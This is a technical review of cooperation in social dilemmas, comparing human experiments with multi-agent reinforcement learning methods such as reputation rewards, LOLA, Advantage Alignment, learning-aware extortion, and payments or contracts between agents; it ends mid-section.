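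In seven of the episodes, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the remaining seven, the other players all looked alike, and participants saw only their own bar. Half the groups played the identifiable episodes first, and the other half started with the anonymous ones.

To check that the game was a social dilemma for people, the researchers counted a participant as a cleaner if they had cleaned on at least 76 of an episode's 2,000 steps. A participant collected, on average,

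- 372 apples when everyone was a cleaner;
- 466 apples as the only free rider;
- 150 apples as the only cleaner;
- 110 apples when nobody was a cleaner.

People therefore had a reason to free ride on cleaners, but a lone cleaner did better than people in a group with no cleaners. This may be why returns did not fall over the seven episodes of each condition, unlike contributions in ordinary public goods games, where a lone contributor always loses by contributing.

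The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five. Both agents and people cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable.

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group points per episode | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
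| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Only the differences between conditions can be compared between people and agents, because the game was set up differently for each. People's episodes were twice as long, and their apples grew back more than twice as fast in a clean river. Their apples also grew at full speed until 30 percent of the river was dirty, while for agents any waste slowed growth. People's higher totals therefore do not mean that they played better than the agents.

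Those differences were much larger for the agents than for people. Being identifiable raised the agents' returns by 78 percent and people's by 25 percent. The paper's conclusion that anonymity "destroys" cooperation is too strong for the human results. Anonymous groups of people still did 85 percent as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80 percent as much.

### The reputation reward

The agents in this experiment had a social reward based on cleaning instead of apples. Each agent's recent cleaning, c, goes up by 1 on every step when it cleans and otherwise fades by 3 percent per step. If c̄ is the group average, the agent's extra reward is

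−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0).

The researchers drew α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20 at random for each agent. At typical values of 2.7 and 0.18, an agent 3 units behind the average loses 8.1 points per step, and one 3 units ahead loses 0.54.

If nobody cleans, nobody loses anything, so the reward gives agents no direct incentive to clean. But if one of five agents cleans for a single step, its c rises to 1 and the average rises to 0.2. The cleaner loses 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.14 points, while each of the others loses 0.2 × 2.7 = 0.54. The others therefore have a stronger reason to catch up than the cleaner has to stop, and the group's level of cleaning tends to rise.

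Trained agents lose few points to this penalty compared with what they earn from apples. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty only nudges the group towards discovering cleaning, but that doesn't follow, because agents that have learned to avoid a penalty lose few points to it however strong it is.

### Two readings of the same data

Many of the same researchers had already published these results in *Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021). The two papers report the same numbers but interpret them differently.

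According to the 2021 paper, when agents and people can be identified, a motive to gain a good reputation leads them to take turns cleaning the river instead of dividing it into territories. On this account, the model "accurately predicts" human behaviour because it includes the motive that people have.

The 2025 paper, on which McKee is not an author, makes a weaker claim. It treats the effect of anonymity on people as a fact that any model should reproduce, and offers the reputation reward as one way to do so. It explicitly does not claim that reputation is why people cooperate. It also attributes turn-taking to how easy it is to learn. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarcer, which is a cue for another agent to go and clean. Territories are harder to discover, because five agents moving at random are unlikely to keep to separate parts of the river.

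The evidence better supports the more cautious reading, but even that reading's account of turn-taking fits agents better than people. The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate perfectly. If all five were equally likely to make each trip, regardless of who went before, the score would average about 0.59. People scored 0.62 when identifiable and 0.58 when anonymous, so their order was close to random. The chance level would be lower if some players cleaned more often than others, so people may have rotated slightly. Only the identifiable agents, who scored 0.75, clearly took turns.

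### Do people cooperate for the same reason as the model?

A model can reproduce a pattern in human behaviour without sharing its cause, and part of the match here follows from how the researchers built the model. The agents calculate their penalty from what they observe of the others' cleaning, and the anonymous condition degrades that information. The 2021 paper describes this as hiding the cleaning of distant agents, and the 2025 paper as adding noise. Either change makes the social reward less reliable, so one would expect the agents to clean less.

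The formula also fits motives other than reputation. It compares an agent's own cleaning with the group's and does not depend on whether the others can see what the agent does. It could equally describe a conditional cooperator who matches the others' effort, or someone who thinks work should be shared fairly. The anonymous condition would also affect people with these motives, since it hid the others' contributions as well as their identities.

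The experiment provides some direct evidence that reputation mattered. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 when identifiable and 1.8 when anonymous. But they gave these ratings after playing, and the bars may have affected their play in other ways, because players who could see who had cleaned recently also knew whose turn it was and whom to fine.

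A better test would let players see everyone else's contributions while hiding their own from the group. People who care about their reputation should then clean less, while people who only match the others should clean as much as before. Neither paper reports such a condition.

Hughes and colleagues argue that earlier rewards, including guilt and envy, could not explain the effect of anonymity because they depend on how rewards are distributed, not on who receives them. They did not test this by training agents with those rewards under both conditions. Inequity aversion also did not help explain people's strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it fitted their behaviour in public goods games less well than learning from payoffs did.

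### Does a social reward assume the solution?

Critics can object that agents with a social reward cooperate only because their designers rewarded them for it. The objection is strongest when the reward is the group's total. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2018 that using such a reward presupposes altruism without explaining how individuals develop it. They chose inequity aversion because economists had already used it to explain individual behaviour in other experiments.

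Their results also show that the outcome was not simply built into the reward. The guilt term includes apples but not cleaning, so the agents had to learn that cleaning would reduce it. The same term did little in Harvest, envy did nothing in Clean Up, and neither worked when it came late. In Wei and colleagues' study, even rewarding agents with their pair's average did not get both members to clean.

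The reputation reward is more open to the objection because it measures cleaning directly, so the agents never have to work out which behaviour helps the group. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that agents might instead learn a norm from one another, perhaps with competition between groups to eliminate harmful norms. People in the experiment also had help, since they learned from the tutorial that dirt slowed the growth of apples, and the bars drew their attention to cleaning.

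Explaining cooperation by a social preference does not explain where the preference comes from. Jane Wang and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by using simulated evolution to set the agents' social rewards. Altruistic rewards did not evolve when selection depended only on an agent's own points, but they could when it also depended on how well the agent's group did.

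## Agents that reciprocate or take account of each other's learning

Social rewards depend on what other agents earn or do. Other remedies leave the reward unchanged. Some designers program reciprocity directly, so that an agent cooperates only as long as its partner does. Others change the learning rule so that an agent takes account of its effect on what its partner learns, and reciprocity can then develop during training.

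### Tit-for-tat with whole policies

Tit-for-tat is easy to program in a prisoner's dilemma because every move is either cooperation or defection. It is harder in Coins, where players collect coloured coins, because a single step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore trained two complete policies by self-play before their agent met its partner. They trained the cooperative policy by rewarding both copies with the sum of their points, and the selfish policy by rewarding each copy with only its own points.

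The agent starts a game with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what its partner gains by departing from that policy. When the partner makes an unexpected move, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times, half with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one, assuming both players cooperate from then on. It adds the difference in the partner's average points between the two sets to the total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy until the partner loses more than a set multiple of its gain, and then cooperates again.

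In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection, both compared with mutual cooperation. An agent that aims to take back more than 1.5 times the gain has to defect for two rounds.

The table gives the results in Coins. The grim trigger version treats any departure from the expected moves as defection and then stays selfish.

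| | Points against its own kind | Points against a selfish partner, relative to a selfish agent | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of being selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperative** | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| **Always selfish** | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| **Grim trigger** | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| **Two-policy tit-for-tat** | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only the tit-for-tat agent made cooperation the better choice for its partner. Grim trigger failed because two separately trained cooperative policies rarely make the same moves, so it soon mistook a harmless difference for defection. The tit-for-tat agent ignores such differences if they bring the partner no extra points.

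Unlike ordinary tit-for-tat, this agent returns to cooperation after a fixed time even if the partner is still defecting, so a partner that always defects can exploit it repeatedly. Foerster and colleagues object that the reciprocity is coded by hand, which limits how widely the method applies. The designers also have to decide in advance what counts as cooperation, and training the cooperative policy requires both players' rewards.

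### Judging a partner by results

The tit-for-tat agent has to see its partner's moves and run many simulations. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, replaced both requirements with a simple rule, which is to cooperate as long as one's own rewards are high enough. The threshold for the average reward is

T = (1 − α) × (reward when both cooperate) + α × (reward when exploited),

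where α sets how lenient the agent is. With payoffs of 3 and 0 and α = 0.1, the agent cooperates while its average is above 2.7.

They tested the rule in a game called Fishery, in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Fish appear on one side, swim across and mature on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so cooperating means leaving the young fish for the partner. Agents following the rule cooperated with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

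An average responds slowly, however. After 90 rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent in the example above would not retaliate until its partner had defected ten times.

Random rewards cause a similar delay. In a version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. An agent that judged its partner by results did about as well in this game as the two-policy tit-for-tat agent. In a second version, the other player instead had a 10 percent chance of losing 20 points, which is the same average loss. Over games of 1,000 steps, a partner playing with the agent that judged by results earned 5.7 points more by being selfish than by cooperating. With the tit-for-tat agent, which estimates how much the partner can expect to gain from each unexpected move, the partner still earned 2.5 points more by cooperating.

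### Estimating the partner's interests

Both of these methods use the two players' rewards to train the cooperative policy. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoid this by having the agent estimate its partner's interests from its own. The agent learns the value Q of each pair of actions to itself and a model of how the partner responds to each of its actions. It then adds the value it would get if the two players swapped places:

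Q_C = Q(own action, partner's action) + α Q(partner's predicted action, own action).

In a single round with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a weight α of 1 on the partner's payoff, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 4 + 0 = 4 if the model predicts that the partner will cooperate. If it predicts that the partner will defect, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases, and a selfish learner trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, exploited it, earning 3.7 per round while the cooperative agent earned 0.7.

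The full method also learns a hostile policy, which subtracts the second term instead of adding it. The agent adds up how far its partner's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperator, and switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps when the total gets too high. A selfish PPO learner paired with this agent learned to cooperate, and the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points per round, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. The result was the same whether the agent had trained beforehand or was still learning alongside its partner.

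The benefit was smaller in a two-player version of Clean Up. Two PPO learners earned 14 points together, a PPO learner with the switching agent earned 16, and one with the always-cooperative agent earned 18. These differences are within the variation between runs. Punishment made the PPO learner clean more, but much of the difficulty in this game lies in dividing the work, which punishment does not solve.

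Morri and colleagues emphasise that their agent observes only its own reward. It does not simply maximise that reward, because the added term acts like altruism towards a partner whose interests the agent has to guess. The guess requires both players to have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same order. The method still worked when the two players' payoffs differed in size.

### Anticipating the partner's next update

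Foerster and colleagues left the agent's objective selfish and added no rule for switching policies. Their algorithm, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), assumes that the partner is about to take one ordinary policy-gradient step. The agent then maximises its reward after that step instead of before it. If each policy has one parameter, the update is

change in θ₁ = α [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) ].

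V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected total rewards, θ₁ and θ₂ are their parameters, α is the agent's learning rate, and η is the learning rate it assumes for its partner. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second term multiplies the effect of a change in the partner's policy on the agent's expected reward by the effect of the agent's own policy on the partner's next learning step.

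A simplified donation game shows what the extra term does. Suppose agent 1 returns each act of cooperation with probability r and otherwise defects, while agent 2 cooperates with probability x whatever happens. Ignoring discounting, agent 1 earns bx − crx per round and agent 2 earns brx − cx. With b = 3, c = 1 and r = x = 0.5:

- The ordinary gradient for r is −cx = −0.5, so a naive learner reciprocates less.
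- Agent 1 gains b − cr = 2.5 for each unit by which x rises.
- Each unit by which r rises adds b = 3 to the slope that agent 2 follows when it updates x.
- With η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.75, and the total is +0.25.

Agent 1 therefore learns to reciprocate more, even though doing so costs it points against the partner's current policy.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 for constant cooperation, while two naive learners averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues reported a tit-for-tat frequency of 81 percent for the LOLA agents. When the agents used gradients estimated from sampled games, they averaged −1.17 and the frequency was 66 percent.

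A selfish designer would also have a reason to choose LOLA. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 and its partner −1.54, both better than the −1.99 that each of two naive learners earned in the same comparison. The naive learner could do better still by switching to LOLA, since two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. When an agent anticipated one level further, by assuming its partner was using LOLA, both players did slightly worse.

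### The costs of looking ahead

LOLA needs the partner's parameters, which a real competitor would not reveal. It can estimate them from the partner's behaviour, but agents that did this cooperated less in Coins. They took coins of their own colour about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for agents that knew each other's parameters. The second derivatives in the update also take a lot of computation, and they are noisy when the agent estimates them from sampled games.

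LOLA's update assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other's learning without having to adapt in return. LOLA can also push agents away from stable points where ordinary learners would stay. *COLA* tries to correct the mistaken assumption by learning updates that remain correct when both agents anticipate each other. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses another weakness, that LOLA can give different updates to two policies that behave identically if their parameters differ.

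*LOQA* (2024) drops the imagined learning step. It assumes only that the partner tends to choose the actions with the highest value to itself. An agent can then influence its partner by changing what the partner's actions lead to.

### The Advantage Alignment update

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduces this idea to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. The change uses each action's advantage, A = Q − V, which is how much higher the expected return is after that action than the average from that state.

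The derivation assumes that the partner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ₂), where Q₂ is the action's value to the partner and β sets how strongly the partner responds to value. The agent benefits when the partner takes more of the actions that help the agent, meaning those with a positive A₁. It can make such an action more likely by raising Q₂, which depends on what the agent does afterwards. The agent should therefore favour moves that benefit the partner (those with a positive A₂) after a helpful action and avoid them after a harmful one.

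Each of the agent's moves at time t comes after all of the partner's earlier actions, so the effects add up. Without discounting, and with an approximation that ignores the constant that makes the partner's probabilities sum to 1, the extra weight on the move is β times the sum of the agent's past advantages times the partner's present advantage. The published version also gives older rounds less weight:

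A* = A₁(t) + βγ [ Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k) ] A₂(t), summed over all earlier times k < t.

An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm can use A* in place of the usual advantage, without second derivatives or access to the partner's parameters. The agent does need to estimate the partner's advantages, which the basic algorithm does using the partner's rewards.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, defecting has advantages of the opposite signs, β = 1, and γ = 0.9. If the discounted sum of past advantages is +1.5, the extra term for cooperating is 0.9 × 1.5 × 2 = 2.7.

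| | Adjusted advantage of cooperating | Adjusted advantage of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | −1 | +1 |
| After past gains (+1.5) | +1.7 | −1.7 |
| After past losses (−1.5) | −3.7 | +3.7 |

The sign of the past total determines whether the agent learns to help or harm its partner. Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA and, under certain conditions, LOLA contain terms of the same form. In a 16-round prisoner's dilemma, their agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat.

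Advantage Alignment was also tested in a bargaining game where two agents bid between 0 and 5 for items that are worth 5 to one of them and 1 to the other. An agent that bids p for an item worth v receives pv divided by the sum of the two bids or by 5, whichever is larger. With two items, one worth more to each agent, both agents earn 3 if they bid 5 for everything, and 4.33 if they each bid 5 for the item they value more and 1 for the other. But an agent that bids 5 for both items while the other still bids 1 for the item it values less earns 4.67. PPO agents bid high for everything, and PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated but let selfish agents exploit them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation.

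Duque and colleagues also proved that the update preserves every Nash equilibrium. They present this as an advantage over methods that disturb stable outcomes, but always defecting is also a Nash equilibrium. The extra term can keep agents from drifting into mutual defection, but by this theorem it cannot move them out of it.

### How extortion turns into cooperation

LOLA agents try to influence each other for selfish reasons, so it is not obvious why they end up sharing the gains equally. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues offer an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. They define a learning-aware agent as one that maximises its own total reward over many games while observing a partner that updates its policy between games.

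A learning-aware agent that faces a naive learner learns extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies of this kind in 2012. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, an example is to cooperate with the following probabilities:

- 0.8 after both players cooperated;
- 0.3 after cooperating while the partner defected;
- 0.5 after defecting while the partner cooperated;
- 0 after both defected.

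A partner that always defects against this extortion strategy ends up with 0 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0.43. A naive learner therefore moves towards cooperation, and the extortioner earns 1.29, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. Learning-aware agents found such policies even when they started out always defecting.

If two players both use the extortion strategy above, they eventually both defect and earn nothing from then on. Each would earn more by giving in to the other's extortion and cooperating more often. When Meulemans and colleagues paired two agents that had learned to extort naive learners, further training made both cooperative.

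Cooperation also depended on the mix of agents in training. A group with both naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, while a group with only learning-aware agents kept defecting. In the second group, no agent saw its partner learn from one game to the next, so none could discover that reciprocating would change the partner's behaviour. Agents can see that effect when they play naive learners, and playing other learning-aware agents then makes extortion unprofitable.

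This account also predicts that LOLA should fail when agents look too many learning steps ahead. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy. After a few steps, the modeled partner still behaves much like the real one, which is itself an extortioner, but after many steps it becomes easy to extort. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, LOLA agents that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, but those that looked far ahead tried to extort each other and earned little. The policy from one of these failed runs extorted a new naive learner, so the agents had not simply learned to always defect.

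The method still needs a learning rule that accounts for two effects. A naive learner updates from a batch of many games played in parallel, so a single move changes its update only slightly, but the updated policy then affects every game in the next batch. Meulemans and colleagues' algorithm weighs both effects correctly. When they trained the same network with an earlier algorithm that gave too much weight to the current game, the whole group learned to defect.

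They also tested pairs in a small version of Clean Up where agents can freeze each other with a beam. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to fire the beam less often. Pairs of learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more equally than pairs trained by the earlier methods.

### Cooperation from a varied pool of partners

Meulemans and colleagues had to build two kinds of learner, one that updates quickly and one that observes it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce both roles in a single agent if its partners are varied enough.

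Their agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds with the payoffs of the donation game above. Each agent was a recurrent neural network that could use the full history of the game. It played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with a one-round memory. Each fixed strategy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced.

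Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. One was a standard actor–critic method that maximised the agent's own reward. The other learned to predict the whole course of a game, simulated 15 rounds ahead, and shifted its choices towards actions that led to more reward. Across 10 random seeds, agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with other learning agents.

Cooperation disappeared after either of two changes:

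- When the researchers removed the fixed strategies and trained the agents only with each other, they ended in mutual defection.
- When the researchers told the agents at the start of each game which fixed strategy they faced, or that they faced another learner, they also ended in mutual defection.

Agents learned from playing against the fixed strategies to work out how an unfamiliar partner behaves and adapt within the game. They did not learn cooperation directly from these strategies, because random strategies do not reciprocate on average, and agents defected heavily against those that did not resemble tit-for-tat. Labels removed the need to work out a partner's behaviour and adapt to it, because an agent could use one policy for known fixed strategies and another for other learners.

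The researchers tested the rest of the explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good response to each one within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because its partner adapted to pressure within the game just as a naive learner does between games. Finally, they paired two agents that had learned extortion. Each adapted to the other's pressure by cooperating more, and training reinforced the change.

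The last stage was reliable only for the predictive algorithm. Pairs of actor–critic extortioners moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The actor–critic agents in the full mixed pool did cooperate, so cooperation may be harder to reach from fully formed extortion than when agents learn everything together. Weis and colleagues tuned the actor–critic method's settings separately for each experiment and reported the best ones, so its success may depend on this tuning.

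The result shows that whether independent learners defect depends partly on their memory and training partners. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners met only each other, could remember only one round and defected. Weis and colleagues' actor–critic agents also learned only from their own reward, but they had a longer memory and a wider range of partners, and they cooperated. Agents with the same network defected when they trained only with each other, so a longer memory was not enough by itself.

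### Does this resemble human reciprocity?

LOLA and Advantage Alignment produce strategies like tit-for-tat, which is among the strategies people use most, so their play is closer to people's than the Q-learners' win-stay lose-shift is. People arrive at these strategies differently, because in the laboratory they cannot inspect a partner's parameters or calculate how the partner will update them. Many people also cooperate in the first round of their first game.

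Weis and colleagues' agents are a better parallel to people because they train with many partners and then adapt to a new one during a single game, as a person does when meeting a stranger. This fits Kasberger and colleagues' suggestion that people cooperate more than Q-learners because they have had a lifetime of practice with other people. It is not direct evidence, because the experiment had no human subjects and people meet partners who are far from random.

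The labels gave the agents a fixed partner's exact strategy before the first move. People who can recognise a player know what that player has done, but must still work out what the player will do next, so the harmful effect of labels need not conflict with the finding that people clean a shared river more when others can identify them.

Extortion may work less well on people than on naive learners. A naive learner accepts any share that is better than nothing, but in Normann and colleagues' pricing experiment, many people gave up earnings to come out ahead of an algorithm. Such people might well prefer mutual defection to cooperating with a partner who takes three quarters of the gains.

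People resemble Peysakhovich and Lerer's result-based agents in responding strongly to results. In an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues (2009), one person chose between a die that usually split money fairly and one that usually split it unfairly. The other person's response depended heavily on how the die landed, even though only the choice of die showed the first person's intentions. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that such habits work fairly well in many situations, and conclude that good agents will need to consider both intentions and results.

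### More than two players

Most of this evidence comes from two-player games, where it is clear who defected and any retaliation falls on the defector. Morri and colleagues restrict their method to pairs for this reason. In a larger group, an agent that judges only by its own rewards cannot tell who lowered them, and if it stops cooperating, it also hurts those who cooperated. Meulemans and colleagues trained groups of agents, but the agents still played in pairs.

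Advantage Alignment is the exception. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives an update for any number of players that sums the extra term over all the other players. Each of their present advantages is multiplied by the same number, the sum of the agent's own past advantages, so the update does not distinguish between one player that has exploited the agent and five that have helped it. It favours actions that help the group if the agent has done well, and actions that harm the group if the agent has done badly.

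Group-wide reciprocity still helped in a seven-player harvesting game, where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Duque and colleagues tested five copies of their Advantage Alignment agent alongside two exploitative agents from the game's standard test scenarios. On a scale where a random agent scores 0, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. They kept more of the apple patches alive for longer than PPO agents did, including PPO agents trained on the group's total reward. The 1.63 score comes from the best of ten training runs, so it doesn't show how reliably the method performs this well.

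## Payments, contracts and choice of partner

Some remedies for defection change the game itself, unlike reciprocity or taking account of other agents' learning. They let players promise to pay each other for cooperating, sign contracts that fine defectors, or choose whom to play with.

### How a promise changes the payoffs

Take the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Before choosing a move, each player makes a binding promise to pay the other h points if the other cooperates.

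| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | h, 5 − h |
| **Defect** | 5 − h, h | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5 − h, so the promised payment h must be above T − R = 2. Against a defector, cooperating is better if h is above P − S = 1. Any promised payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does. When both players cooperate, the two payments cancel, so the promises cost them nothing.

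Selfish players would not promise more than they had to. If both promises are above 2, either player can lower theirs slightly and the partner will still cooperate. If players can promise any amount, the only stable promise is exactly 2, which leaves the partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting when the other player cooperates. If they can promise only whole points, 3 is also stable.

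If the payoff for cooperating alone, S, is −2 instead of 0, any equal promise from 2 to 3 is stable. But such promises no longer make cooperation safe. At h = 2.5, a player does better by cooperating with a cooperator (3 rather than 2.5) and defecting against a defector (1 rather than 0.5), so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria once the players have made their promises.

If only one player promises a payment, that player still gains by defecting under the original payoffs, and the partner cooperates for any payment above 1. At h = 1.5, the payer defects and earns 3.5, more than it would from mutual cooperation, while the partner earns 1.5.

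### People who can pay for cooperation

Andreoni and Varian tested mutual promises of payment in 1999, in a game where large enough payments made cooperation the best choice whatever the partner did. In *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) studied three harder games, in which the payments that theory predicts left both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibria. Their 144 students played 25 rounds each, with partners drawn at random every round, and the computer enforced every promise. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

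| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Varian | 26 | 50.5 |
| Charness and colleagues, game 1 | 15.8 | 53.9 |
| Game 2 | 17.5 | 68.1 |
| Game 3 | 10.8 | 42.9 |

Payments therefore raised cooperation substantially, even though the students could not expect to keep the same partner for long. These students may have been better than most people at working out what to offer, because the researchers recruited those with high grades or a degree in mathematics or science.

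About two thirds of the pairs promised enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. When a payment only just made up for the gain from defecting, people cooperated less than when both payments were more than sufficient, by 18 to 38 percentage points depending on the game. The theoretical minimum of 2 in the example above would therefore probably be too low for people. Charness and colleagues compare a minimal payment to an offer of nothing in a bargaining game, which the other side can reject without losing anything to punish selfishness.

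In game 2, both players cooperated in 23 of the 27 cases where each promised 9 cents. With these promises, a player earned 1 cent more by cooperating than by defecting if the partner cooperated, but 7 cents less if the partner defected. Cooperating was therefore worthwhile only for a player at least 7/8 sure that the partner would cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people mostly defect when cooperation requires that much trust. The promises in game 2 may have reassured players, since someone who offers enough to secure cooperation has little reason to defect afterwards. Players also chose the amounts themselves, so the pairs that settled on 9 cents may have been unusually cooperative.

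Fairness had a limited effect on cooperation. Equal payments made mutual cooperation 21 percentage points more likely than payments that widened the gap in earnings did. Payments that narrowed the gap also helped, but mainly by making the player who gained from them more cooperative.

Bracht (2010) let one player in a trust game offer to pay the other for cooperating. When the efficient outcome was possible, pairs reached it two thirds of the time, but there were signs that payment made some people less willing to cooperate unpaid.

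### Agents that learn what to pay

An ordinary reinforcement learner has trouble discovering that payments are useful. The payment costs it points now, while the partner's behaviour changes only after many learning updates, often several games later. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, therefore gave each agent a second network, separate from its policy, that decides how much to reward the others for each action. Training repeats four steps:

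1. The agents play a game and receive rewards from the game and from each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy on the total.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payments in the direction that would have raised its own reward from the second game, minus a weighted cost for what it paid in the first.

How heavily an agent weighs the cost of its payments can determine whether it keeps paying. Suppose both players of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game cooperate half the time, and the recipient uses the one-parameter policy described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each extra point promised for cooperation raises the recipient's probability of cooperating by about 0.006 after one update. This increase earns the payer about 0.02 points in the next game, but the promise costs an average of 0.5 points in the current one. An agent that counted the whole cost against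 the effect of a single update would stop paying. Yang and colleagues list as an open problem that the cost can drive payments to zero before their benefit appears.

Two such agents learned to cooperate almost constantly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When one was paired with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, it paid its partner to cooperate but defected itself, which is consistent with the calculation for a one-sided promise.

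The method also produced a division of labour. In the game Escape Room, one agent must lose a point by pulling a lever before another can leave through a door and gain 10. Ordinary learners never managed this reliably, while pairs of paying agents came close to the maximum total of 9. In two-player Clean Up, one agent cleaned the river while the other ate nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected almost as much as a central controller trained on their joint reward.

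The payments in Clean Up became less accurate over time. Early in training, the harvesting agent paid more for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it paid for misses too, probably because its partner had stopped missing and the harvesting agent no longer had examples of misses to learn from.

An agent needs its partner's parameters and learning rule to calculate how a payment will change the partner's policy. An agent that lacks the parameters can estimate them if it knows the partner's observations, actions and rewards. Agents that used estimates still solved Escape Room, but more slowly. Recipients cannot refuse a payment. The part of the payer that chooses moves learns as if its payments were free.

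### Contracts that every agent can veto

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) replaced separate payments with a single contract. One agent proposes a rule for transferring rewards, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rule might be that a defector pays the other player h points. This produces the same payoffs as two promises of h, so in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, with any fine above 2, cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Since the fine applies to both players, neither can undercut it after signing.

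The researchers proved that, when agents can see the whole state of the game and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every equilibrium in which no one relies on an empty threat yields the highest possible total reward. But the proposer takes all of the gain. In the example, each player earns 1 if the contract is rejected. The proposer can therefore demand a signing fee of 2, which leaves the partner with 3 − 2 = 1 and the proposer with 5. A selfish partner loses nothing by accepting. People would probably refuse, since many participants in Normann and colleagues' pricing experiment gave up earnings to avoid falling behind. Letting several agents propose contracts does not solve this, because the highest total reward is then no longer guaranteed.

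Contracts can also help where reciprocity doesn't. In one of the test games, an ambulance loses 100 points for every step it spends on the road, while the cars in front of it lose only 1. The cars gain nothing by letting it through unless the ambulance pays them. Trained agents learned to use a contract for such payments and earned about as much in total as a central controller.

In Clean Up and Harvest, agents often failed to learn the contract and the game together, because an agent cannot tell what a contract is worth until the others have learned to respond to it. The researchers therefore trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts first, then let them learn which contracts to propose and accept. Groups of up to eight agents trained this way matched or beat a central controller in every case except Harvest with two agents, where there was so much room that selfish learners did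 best.

Designers had already chosen which behaviour to pay for or fine, so the agents had to learn only the size of the payment. The Clean Up contracts paid up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste removed, and the Harvest contracts fined agents for taking apples from sparse patches. Like the reputation reward for cleaning, these contracts give agents information about which behaviour helps the group.

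### Payments when the rewards change

A fixed payment works only for rewards of a certain size. A promise of 2.5 is enough in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, but if every payoff is ten times larger, the gain from defecting is 20 and the same promise has almost no effect. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by basing transfers on the rewards.

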